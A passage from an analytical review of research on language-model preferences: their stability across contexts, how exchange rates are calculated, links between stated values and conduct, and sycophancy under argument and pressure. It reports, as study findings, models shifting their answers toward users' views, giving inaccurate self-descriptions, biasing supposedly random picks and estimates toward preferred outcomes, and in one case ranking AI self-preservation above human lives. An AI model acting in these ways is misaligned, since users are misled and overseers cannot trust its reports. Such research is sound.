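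For the 50 outcomes, the results can support either side. The rankings from any two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Spearman's formula for the correlation between two rankings shows how both can be true:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places an outcome moves and n is the number of outcomes. With n = 50 and ρ = 0.96, the squared moves add up to 833, or about 17 per outcome. A typical outcome can therefore move about four places with the correlation still at 0.96. Nuclear war stays near the bottom and saved lives stay well above debts, while outcomes ranked close together change places.

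The 60.8% figure also makes the effect look larger than it is, because it counts every outcome that moved significantly in at least one of ten comparisons between contexts. On average, 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly in a single comparison. Outcomes that moved at all therefore did so in an average of 3.6 of the ten comparisons, close to the four expected if only one context differed from the others.

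Outcome rankings in Reddit posts differed most from those in the other contexts, by about 3.0 places on average. The neutral context came second, at about 2.7, and the other three were at about 2.3. The neutral prompt is also a context, because the model still has to work out what kind of text should follow a bare question. It wrote in a formal, essay-like style with more hedging than in any other context, and it tended to reach a verdict in the last third of its reasoning, compared with around the middle in a news article. All five models were also more favourable to the Global North in the neutral context than they were on average. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities come from this kind of prompt, so they describe one slightly unusual context and can't stand in for an average over the others.

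Rankings were least stable for outcomes about animals, human lives and the model's own survival, and most stable for world events. Some of this reflects the makeup of the list. The 14 outcomes about human life describe one death averted or one healthy year of life added in each of seven regions. A model that values people equally would be almost indifferent between regions, so small shifts could reorder them. The survival category has only four outcomes, and three of the five models kept them in the same order in every context. Still, some of the reversals would matter to anyone relying on the model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

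Claude's rankings shifted by a statistically significant amount in 33% of comparisons, the most of the five models, and the smallest Llama's did in 12%, the fewest. The average move in rank was almost the same for both, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama, so Claude's shifts were easier to distinguish from noise but no bigger. This need not contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with scale, because a capable model may well have a coherent order within each context even if that order changes slightly between contexts.

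Shifts like these can be regular enough to count as conditional dispositions. All five models moved towards the Global South in a vlog script. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) made models choose between pairs of competing values and found that pressure repeatedly moved them from pleasure and exploration towards security and achieving goals. Models defended self-direction when the prompt described it negatively, but gave it a lower priority under pressure.

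### What an exchange rate measures

The most quoted results of this research are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues reported that the exchange rate for the median pair of outcomes shifts 2.47-fold between contexts. The two studies calculate these rates differently, and the second method is sensitive to a choice unrelated to the model.

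Trhlik and colleagues divide one utility by another, |μA/μB|. Forced choices reveal only differences between utilities, so this ratio depends on which outcome counts as zero. Adding 1 to every μ, for example, changes the ratios but leaves every probability in Thurstone's formula the same. Trhlik and colleagues chose "no change from the current state" as zero.

In an invented example, a model writing a news article has a utility of 2.4 for averting a death, 1.2 for saving 100 dogs, 0.2 for receiving $100, 0 for no change and −1.0 for owing $10,000. When it writes a Reddit post, the utilities of saving the dogs and receiving the $100 each fall by 0.1, and the others stay the same.

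| Exchange rate | Outcome set to zero | News article | Reddit post | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death averted / 100 dogs | No change | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.09-fold |
| Death averted / $100 | No change | 12.0 | 24.0 | 2.00-fold |
| Death averted / 100 dogs | Owing $10,000 | 1.55 | 1.62 | 1.05-fold |
| Death averted / $100 | Owing $10,000 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 1.09-fold |

The value of a life in hundred-dollar gifts doubles in the second row because the divisor falls from 0.2 to 0.1. With σ = 1, the only change in the model's behaviour is that it picks $100 over no change 53% of the time instead of 56%. In the last row the model makes the same choices, and the exchange rate barely changes.

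The zero point can also move on its own. Suppose the Reddit context leaves the death, the dogs and the $100 at their original utilities but makes "no change" less attractive by 0.5. Setting "no change" back to zero adds 0.5 to every other utility, and the rate between the death and the $100 drops from 12 to 4.1, even though the model's choices between those two haven't changed. This may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which strongly disfavoured the status quo in the Reddit context. Its exchange rate shifted more than 155-fold for one in twenty pairs of outcomes.

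For some purposes, it makes sense to set the utility of "no change" to zero. If a model's utilities obey the rules of expected utility, a ratio of 2 between the utilities of A and B then means that the model would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a 50% chance of A with no change otherwise. But that interpretation requires choices between gambles, which Trhlik and colleagues didn't include.

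The headline figure therefore needs several qualifications. It compares the highest of five rates with the lowest, a gap that would tend to grow with more contexts. Between two contexts, the typical shift is 1.55-fold. Some of the shift would appear even across five runs of the same context, and there is no control to measure how much. When Qwen3 30B answered without first reasoning in context, its median shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. A narrower figure, the shift in the rate between a large sum of money and either averting a death or adding a year of life, seems more reliable. It was about 1.9-fold, and similar for Qwen without reasoning. A gift of a million dollars is probably valued well above "no change" in most contexts, which would make its value a safer divisor.

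Mazeika and colleagues' rates avoid the zero-point problem. They asked about different quantities of each good, fitted a curve U = a ln N + b to the utilities of N units, and worked out which quantities have equal utility. A constant added to every utility cancels. If the curves for two countries have the same slope a, the number of lives in country X that equal one life in country Y is

N = exp((bY − bX) / a)

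This formula has its own weakness, because an exponential magnifies small differences. With an invented slope of 0.3, a difference of 0.69 between the two b's gives an exchange rate of ten lives in X to one in Y. At σ = 1, a model with that difference picks one life in Y over one life in X 69% of the time. That bias is real and troubling, but it is far from a willingness to knowingly let ten people die to save one. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference when asked directly.

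The 2.47-fold shift and the ten-to-one figure were calculated differently, so the shift doesn't show how far the ten-to-one figure would move if GPT-4o were writing a Reddit post. To find out, someone would have to fit the curves again in each context.

### Making an outcome slightly better

Another way to test coherence is to change the options instead of the task. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with 100 "ladders". Each ladder ranks seven versions of one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. The instructions for writing the ladders give the example of a generator that ranges from poor to excellent. The researchers compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model picked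 the version from the ladder.

This gives seven win rates for each ladder and statement. They should never fall as the outcome gets better. In the researchers' example of a curve that passes, the win rates are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If the fifth is 48% instead of 65%, the curve fails because the fifth version wins less often than the fourth.

Across 16 combinations of model and setting, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a text predictor without post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When the models compared two versions from one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't seem to come from an inability to tell which version is better. A model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth, yet choose the fourth over an unrelated statement more often than it chose the fifth over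 that same statement.

Size didn't predict the scores. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, its smaller version Mini 54.1% and the smallest, Nano, 25.3%. Reasoning raised these to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%, so the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super gained only a few points, and GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. In Trhlik and colleagues' outcome experiment, by contrast, reasoning increased the effect of the task on Qwen. Reasoning can apparently make choices more orderly within a context while also making them depend more on the context.

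One objection is that the test fails a whole curve for one small dip. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of a reversal, an 8% chance per step would be enough to produce the average pass rate of 59.5%. Ajayi and colleagues anticipated this and added other measures. On average, the closest curve that moves in only one direction explained 93% of the variation in the win rates, and 77% of curves had a statistically significant upward trend. The version's position on the ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. These results show that the models do respond to improvements, and "incoherent" is too strong a word for most of what the test detects. But not all the dips are trivial. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero and report that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, so a dip will often be a genuine reversal rather than one stray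 answer in 20.

The test can also be too lenient. A model that always picks the unrelated statement has a win rate of zero for all seven versions, and that flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rates, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the lowest share of curves with a significant upward trend (58% with reasoning). Its high pass rates partly reflect cases where the improvements were too small to change its choice.

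The quality of the ladders is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidates, nine passed that check, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones if they passed two other checks, so some dips may be reasonable responses to unintended changes in the text. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less coherent on religion and personal freedom because their training text contains real disagreement on those subjects. This is plausible, but the results by subject are also uncertain, since only one ladder covered religion and three covered personal freedom.

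### What a choice in a Reddit post reveals

The most serious objection to the task experiments is that they may not measure preferences at all. When a model picks an option for a Reddit post, it may be predicting what such a post would say. This is especially likely for the vlog script, which the model has to write in the first person as the user who will deliver it. A speechwriter similarly chooses arguments that suit the politician, and we don't infer that the speechwriter's values change from client to client. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects.

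Some of their results fit the objection well. In the Reddit context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated debts more favourably than elsewhere and was relatively positive about a crash in the US housing market. It is easier to imagine a Reddit user joking about debt or hoping for cheaper houses than a model that comes to want these things whenever someone mentions Reddit. Changing the task also significantly altered answers to factual questions about democracy and life expectancy in 31% of comparisons, not far below the 40% for subjective traits. A different answer about life expectancy doesn't show that a model's values have changed, so a significant shift on a subjective trait isn't enough to show it either.

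The experiments without reasoning help test this objection, because the model answers with a single label and doesn't write any of the post, but their results are mixed. For Qwen, the shifts in exchange rates became much smaller, as we would expect if the objection were right. For Llama 3.3 70B, the number of significant differences between country rankings rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. Part of that rise is statistical, since the model's answers depended less on the order of the options and fewer had to be thrown out. But naming the task is clearly enough to produce the effect, even when the model doesn't write in the voice of a Reddit user.

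Some shifts don't involve a genre. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report released with the model in April 2026, shows that the model's choices between pairs of options change substantially with who is asking and how. That test covers one family of models and a narrow set of questions about the model's own welfare. A model could still be guessing what a particular person wants to hear, so the result only partly answers the objection.

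The objection also applies to the neutral prompt. If a choice in a Reddit post reflects the model's prediction of what a Reddit user would say, a choice after a bare question may reflect its prediction of what an AI assistant would say, which it learned a great deal about in post-training. Whether the model has values apart from the assistant's persona is a question about how models work internally. Zhang and colleagues write a model's expressed values as v = C(P, E), where P is a core stored in the weights, E is the context and C is the reasoning that combines them. The formula is a useful statement of the problem but doesn't solve it, because it fits both a model whose preferences change with E and a model that only plays a different role when E changes.

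Better experiments could test whether the Reddit task affects a model's choices beyond the post it writes. Researchers could ask a model to predict what a typical Reddit poster would choose, then check whether its own choices in the Reddit context move towards that prediction. They could also have it write the post and then make an unrelated choice in the same conversation, such as which of two charities should get a grant. The model was only writing in character if the Reddit lean disappears, but if the lean carries over to the grant, the task has also changed choices outside the post.

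The model's recommendation of a country, policy or charity can influence people who read the post, whether or not it reflects a preference. Whether it does matters more to someone who wants to know what the model would pursue if it were acting on its own. Finding that out requires different evidence, because nothing is at stake in either a bare question or a writing task.

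## Whether models act on the opinions they state

A model that rates animal welfare highly won't necessarily recommend an animal charity to a donor, or write a better grant proposal when the money would go to one. The same weights produce its opinions and its conduct, but nothing in how a model produces text forces them to match. Post-training can teach a model to describe its values in a certain way without changing how it drafts an email. A model could therefore give the same opinion however the question is worded, yet act inconsistently with it. It could also decline to take sides on a questionnaire, as GPT-4 did on the Political Compass, and still favour one side whenever it summarises the news.

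People's words predict their conduct only moderately well. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's intention to do a specific thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. Broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific act at more than 0.2. A weak link between a model's words and its conduct therefore sets models apart from people only if it is weaker than the comparable link in people.

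### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' forced choices, and these utilities predicted new choices well. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. If rankings like these motivate a model, it might do worse work for some people than for others.

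Each model wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt said that the task was a competition and that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a named nationality from terminal illness. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

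Across 8,400 comparisons, texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A plain instruction to try harder had a much larger effect. Texts written with it won 76.8% of the time, and it worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. Texts written for a sponsor that was going to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no cause attached.

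The judges could evidently tell better work from worse, and the models had room to improve, so neither poor judging nor a performance ceiling explains the null result. Win rates didn't rise with the gap in utility, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The confidence interval includes an average advantage of at most 3.6 points, about a seventh of the gain from telling the models to try harder. The estimates for single tasks are less precise, and the interval for grant abstracts extends to 58.3%.

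But a preference can exist without acting as an incentive. A court interpreter who hopes the defendant will go free shouldn't translate any better because of it, and a model that has learned to do every task equally well might likewise do no better when a sponsor promises an outcome it prefers. The models may also have doubted the promise. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both options saved lives, so the model was working for a good cause either way. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the poorer texts may be a mild form of refusal. The experiment does undermine the inference from an orderly ranking to a motive, since these models ranked outcomes consistently but showed no sign in their writing of being motivated by that ranking.

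### Giving advice and making choices

Models' preferences show much more clearly in their behavior when that behavior is itself a choice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the models' advice correlated with the rankings from their measured preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

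However, asking which recipient a model prefers is close to asking which one it recommends. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. Slama and colleagues also had the models answer reading-comprehension questions to win money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no relationship. The differences were under one percentage point. Longer tasks with software tools showed no significant effect, but that test covered only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

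Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences influence even answers that shouldn't depend on them. Models rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, and in a separate conversation picked one of two activities for friends who had asked for a random choice. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell only to 0.53 when the model had a clock, whose digits it could have used as a random number, and to 0.14 when it had a coin-flipping tool. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7, which preferred climbing Mount Baldy to going to a nightclub, read the clock and then adopted a rule that selected the climb. The ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the user, because GPT-5.5's ratings of user welfare predicted its picks almost as well.

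In another of their tests, the user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet. The bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. About 90% of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. The consequences had much more effect here than in Zhou and Ackerman's competition, perhaps because the estimate directly decides where the money goes, while a better essay only improves the chance of winning.

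Betley and colleagues did find one link between preferences and effort. They asked models to send bitcoin to various recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated preference for a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and had at most 17 recipients, so the lowest correlation could be due to chance. Still, models might persist longer for recipients they prefer, even if they don't write better for them.

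*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. More capable models made more coherent choices. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. So choices can be coherent even when a model has to start the task it chooses. But the models chose and started work in the same reply, so the study didn't test whether preferences stated elsewhere would have predicted the choice or the work.

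Preferences that predict one kind of choice may not predict another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers outside a game and used them to predict choices in the game's final round, where no later move could complicate the decision. The most consistent errors concerned the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

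### Questionnaires and everyday requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with their likely replies to 104 real queries from chat logs and advice columns. Each query came with five prepared replies, which earlier research had linked to values and personality traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply resembled their own thinking. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability it gave to the replies linked with that value.

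Language models' answers to two questionnaires on the same ten values produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on the models' replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. Unreliable questionnaires explain little of this gap. If the questionnaires' reliability is 0.74 and the replies contain no noise, correcting for questionnaire unreliability raises the 0.31 correlation only to 0.36 (0.31/√0.74). Noise in the reply scores could explain more. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with, so the questionnaires and reply scores don't simply measure unrelated things.

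Song and colleagues suggest that the wording of questionnaire items reveals which value each one measures, so a model can recognise related items and answer them alike. When they rewrote the items to make the values less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. Some of the stability measured by questionnaires may therefore come from models recognising what the items are testing.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison and included a human control group. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice dilemmas in which each option expressed a different value. Ten models and 47 people filled in a standard values questionnaire and answered the dilemmas, though each person answered only a sample of them. The correlation between the values they declared in the questionnaire and those they chose in the dilemmas was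 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

This doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Each correlation is across only ten values, so anything below about 0.63 could be chance, and the models chose so similarly (correlations of 0.99 or more) that averaging over ten of them adds little. A low correlation also needn't mean hypocrisy, since someone who puts universal welfare first in life may reasonably put security first when a stranger asks how to invest their savings. People and models differ more clearly in how much their choices vary. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so there were real differences between people that their declared profiles could predict, while the models barely differed in their choices.

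Questionnaires for people may ask models about the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about habits that matter in assistants, such as refusing too readily and adding unrequested disclaimers. The 25 models gave very repeatable answers. Contreras also collected 2,500 of their replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample. Across five traits, the correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings averaged 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but its confidence interval included zero. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while raters found it much more guarded.

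Disagreement among the raters can't explain most of this mismatch, because caution was the trait they rated most reliably and its correlation with self-description was −0.14. These traits are manners and habits rather than opinions on contested questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a model that supports gun control will argue for it. It does show that a model can give the same inaccurate description of itself 30 times.

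### Priorities in a decision

Models can also misreport what matters in a choice they are making. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four small or mid-sized models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. They ran every model with and without extended reasoning.

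They then inferred each model's priorities from its choices, using a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βd

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, d is how many levels better A is on an attribute, and β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety 1.0. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy adds 1.5 towards A and safety adds 2.0 towards B. If β₀ is zero and the other attributes are equal, the regression predicts that B will be chosen, and safety is the deciding attribute.

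The regression predicted 80.4% of choices in new problems, but the attribute that the model named matched the regression's deciding attribute only about 61% of the time. The second figure somewhat understates the agreement, because whenever the regression predicts the wrong option, its deciding attribute favours the option the model rejected, and the model would not be expected to name it. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the rate among those would be about 76%. The remaining mismatches could include near-ties between two attributes. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute such as the symmetry of the packaging, so their stated priorities are informative about their choices, but not enough to replace observing those choices.

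### Simulated people

Researchers who use language models in place of survey participants need simulated people to give plausible opinions and behave in line with them. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues tested this with nine open models in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025). They gave each simulated person an age, gender, education and home region, and asked for their preference on a topic such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi. Pairs of simulated people then discussed the topic, and another model scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

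With Gemma 3 12B, agreement between two characters followed the expected trend overall, averaging 3.76 when they had the same preference and 1.90 when their preferences were as far apart as possible. But pairs who both strongly liked something scored about 4.8, while pairs who both strongly disliked it scored only about 2.6. Instructing both characters to take a strong stance should have lowered agreement between complete opponents, but it raised agreement by 0.20. Among those opponents, the characters who had described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed the most.

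Part of the gap between shared likes and shared dislikes could come from the scoring, if the judge sometimes scored two people's criticism of a product as disagreement with each other. That wouldn't explain why stubborn opponents agreed more. A general habit of agreeing, left over from assistant training, is a plausible cause, but the experiment didn't test it. On each of the more detailed tests, at most one of the nine models passed.

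Giving a model a persona can change its survey answers without reliably changing its behaviour. Song and colleagues found that demographic descriptions shifted a model's questionnaire answers in the directions seen among real people, but had no such effect on its replies to everyday queries. A simulation checked only against surveys could therefore look accurate and still get behaviour wrong.

### When a stated opinion predicts conduct

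The predictions are poor partly because broad questions are bad at predicting specific acts, in people as well as models. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared a standard personality questionnaire with questions about a particular act, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards in a risky game. They tested 11 models on four behaviours, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across these settings. The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. Within a single conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, close to the human figure.

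In a single conversation, however, the model can see its own answers, and the questions may push both its answers and its behaviour in the same direction. The researchers repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The last column below shows the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two versions, averaged across models.

| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of the behaviour |
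|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy had an average stability of −0.02, but several models showed strong reversals, including Qwen 235B (−0.96) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (−0.90). These models tended to be most sycophantic after the questionnaire in the settings where they were least sycophantic without it. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that having the questionnaire in the conversation changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Implicit bias was extremely stable, but models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them. A consistently reversed link like this can still be used for prediction, but only if the reversal is known. When the researchers pooled all four tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude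 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link between their answers and their behaviour in separate conversations. Assigning characters to the models made their answers steadier across conversations but didn't restore the link for the other nine.

A model's stated opinion therefore predicts its behavior best when the behavior is nearly the same choice and the context doesn't put strong pressure on the model. Asking a model in a fresh conversation which charities it prefers should give a good forecast of which ones it will recommend, but a poor one of how well it would write a charity's grant proposal. Finding out whether a model gives way to insistent users requires observing it with such users.

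## What argument, pressure and reading do to a model's view

Researchers have tested how models respond to insistent users, debaters, lonely users and long books. They usually report a shift rate, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes. Whether a high rate is a fault depends on why the answers changed. Someone who stops supporting a wealth tax after learning that a similar one raised almost no money shows good judgement. Changing an answer because the user insists, gets upset or belongs to a political party is sycophancy, which means moving towards what the user seems to believe or want without a relevant reason.

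A shift rate doesn't separate changes caused by reasons from changes caused by the user's wishes. To separate them, a study has to vary one while holding the other fixed. The standard arguments on both sides of issues like abortion and gun control are also already in a model's pre-training data. Repeating one gives the model little new information, so a large shift is a little suspicious. It isn't conclusive, because Zaller and Feldman's respondents also changed their answers when a thought they had long held happened to come to mind.

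### The same question before and after

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after a task, with the task still in the context the second time. In the debate task, two models from different developers argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade another using an assigned technique. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words of a political work, such as Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* or John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same works.

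The researchers recorded which of two opposing statements the model chose and what it did in a related task. To test its view on immigration, for example, they had it use software tools to process applications at a border post, where it had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

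| Model | After debate | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed its stated opinion about twice as often as Claude after a debate, but less often after reading. Research changed every model's stated opinions less than reading did, probably because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries in the context.

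Some of these answers would have changed anyway. Geng and colleagues report no control in which a model answers twice with nothing in between. They test whether the share of changed answers differs from zero, but sampling noise alone pushes that share above zero. If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, two independent answers will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would appear to shift on about 25% of questions, the same rate as Claude's after debate. This noise can't push the expected rate above 50%, so it doesn't explain the 61% to 73% that GPT-5 reached in the persuasion task.

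For the political questions, the research results give a rough upper limit on noise, because each figure includes both the model's noise and any effect of the research. Unless research made the answers steadier, noise changed no more than 1.7% of GPT-5's answers and 10.8% of Grok 4's. Grok changed 27.2% of its answers after reading, which leaves about 16 percentage points attributable to the reading. The actions look noisier. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its actions whichever work it read, from Karl Marx to Edmund Burke, and about as many after research. Erratic tool choice would produce the same pattern, so these figures are weak evidence that actions follow opinions.

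The researchers chose debate items on which the two models disagreed. Half were moral dilemmas, and half were borderline requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse, so the results also don't describe contested questions in general. Two models that disagree on a yes-or-no question can reach agreement only if one changes its answer, so a shift rate of zero would not be a good result.

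The results for each persuasion technique are better evidence of whether GPT-5 was responding to reasons. It changed 72.7% of its stated opinions when the persuader relied on facts and research, and 64.4% when the persuader cited respected people who shared the view. An endorsement can be some evidence, but on a moral dilemma it is a poor substitute for an argument. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its opinions slightly more often in response to endorsements (42.2%) than to facts (37.8%).

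Reading generally moved models towards the politics of the work, and conservative works moved them more. Claude changed an average of 27% of its answers after a conservative work and 9% after a progressive one. Geng and colleagues suggest that models had more room to move right because most started on the left. To test whether the relevant passages caused the changes, they blanked out up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers to ten questions after conservative works, so they conclude that a book's overall framing matters more than its specific information. But when Grok read only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 77% of its answers. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book seems to be enough on its own, so the experiment doesn't settle whether Grok was following the reasons or the tone.

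### Arguments with and without an arguer

An argument in a prompt can shift a model's answers even when it isn't attributed to anyone. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models the Political Compass propositions together with an argument for or against each, written by GPT-4. On a scale from −2 to +2, Mistral's average answer was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 with a supporting one and −0.58 with an opposing one. Some answers hardly moved, such as those on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. Others reversed easily, including those on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation.

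No user had taken a side, so "flattery" would be an odd name for the shift. However, the prompt combined a request for the "correct opinion" with an argument for only one side, which could reasonably be taken as a hint. The models were also older and mostly small.

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play a user who wrote five messages in Brazilian Portuguese on each of 38 topics, from abortion to the shape of the Earth. One version of the user supported a claim about the topic, another opposed it and a third was undecided. In half the conversations the user kept pressing for the model's opinion, and in the other half the user argued without ever asking for it. A judge model decided which side the last reply supported. The table shows, for six of the 13 models, how often the model agreed with both the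 supporter and the opponent.

| Model | User asks for an opinion | User only argues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |
| Median of all 13 | 50.0% | 78.9% |

Nogueira and colleagues describe the increase as two- to threefold, but the median grows by a factor of about 1.6. As a control, they ran 148 conversations twice with the same settings, and the verdicts matched 79.1% of the time. A verdict on one topic is therefore uncertain, but noise of that size wouldn't make nearly every model side with the user more often.

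Part of the increase may come from the measure, because when nobody asks for the model's opinion, the judge has to infer it from what the model concedes. A model might concede that banning abortion doesn't stop abortions and still oppose legalisation if asked. The low figures can also mislead, because a model that always contradicts the user depends on the user just as much as one that always agrees. In the arguing condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the side opposite to the user's on about a fifth of topics, whichever side the user was on.

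The study also varied how good the arguer was. When a model had leaned one way with the undecided user, Claude Opus 4.6 moved it to the other side in 71.0% of conversations, and Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, did so in 58.6%. When the model had been neutral, the two succeeded in 83.6% and 77.3% of conversations. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the quality of the argument matters mainly when the model already has a view to change, but the samples are too small to show that the 12-point gap really differs from the 6-point one. The weaker arguer's success is more striking. If models were mostly weighing reasons, replacing a leading model with a much weaker one should have lowered the success rate by more than 12 points. The study didn't include a user who insisted without giving any reasons, which would have shown how much of the weaker arguer's 59% was due to pressure.

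### What changes people's minds

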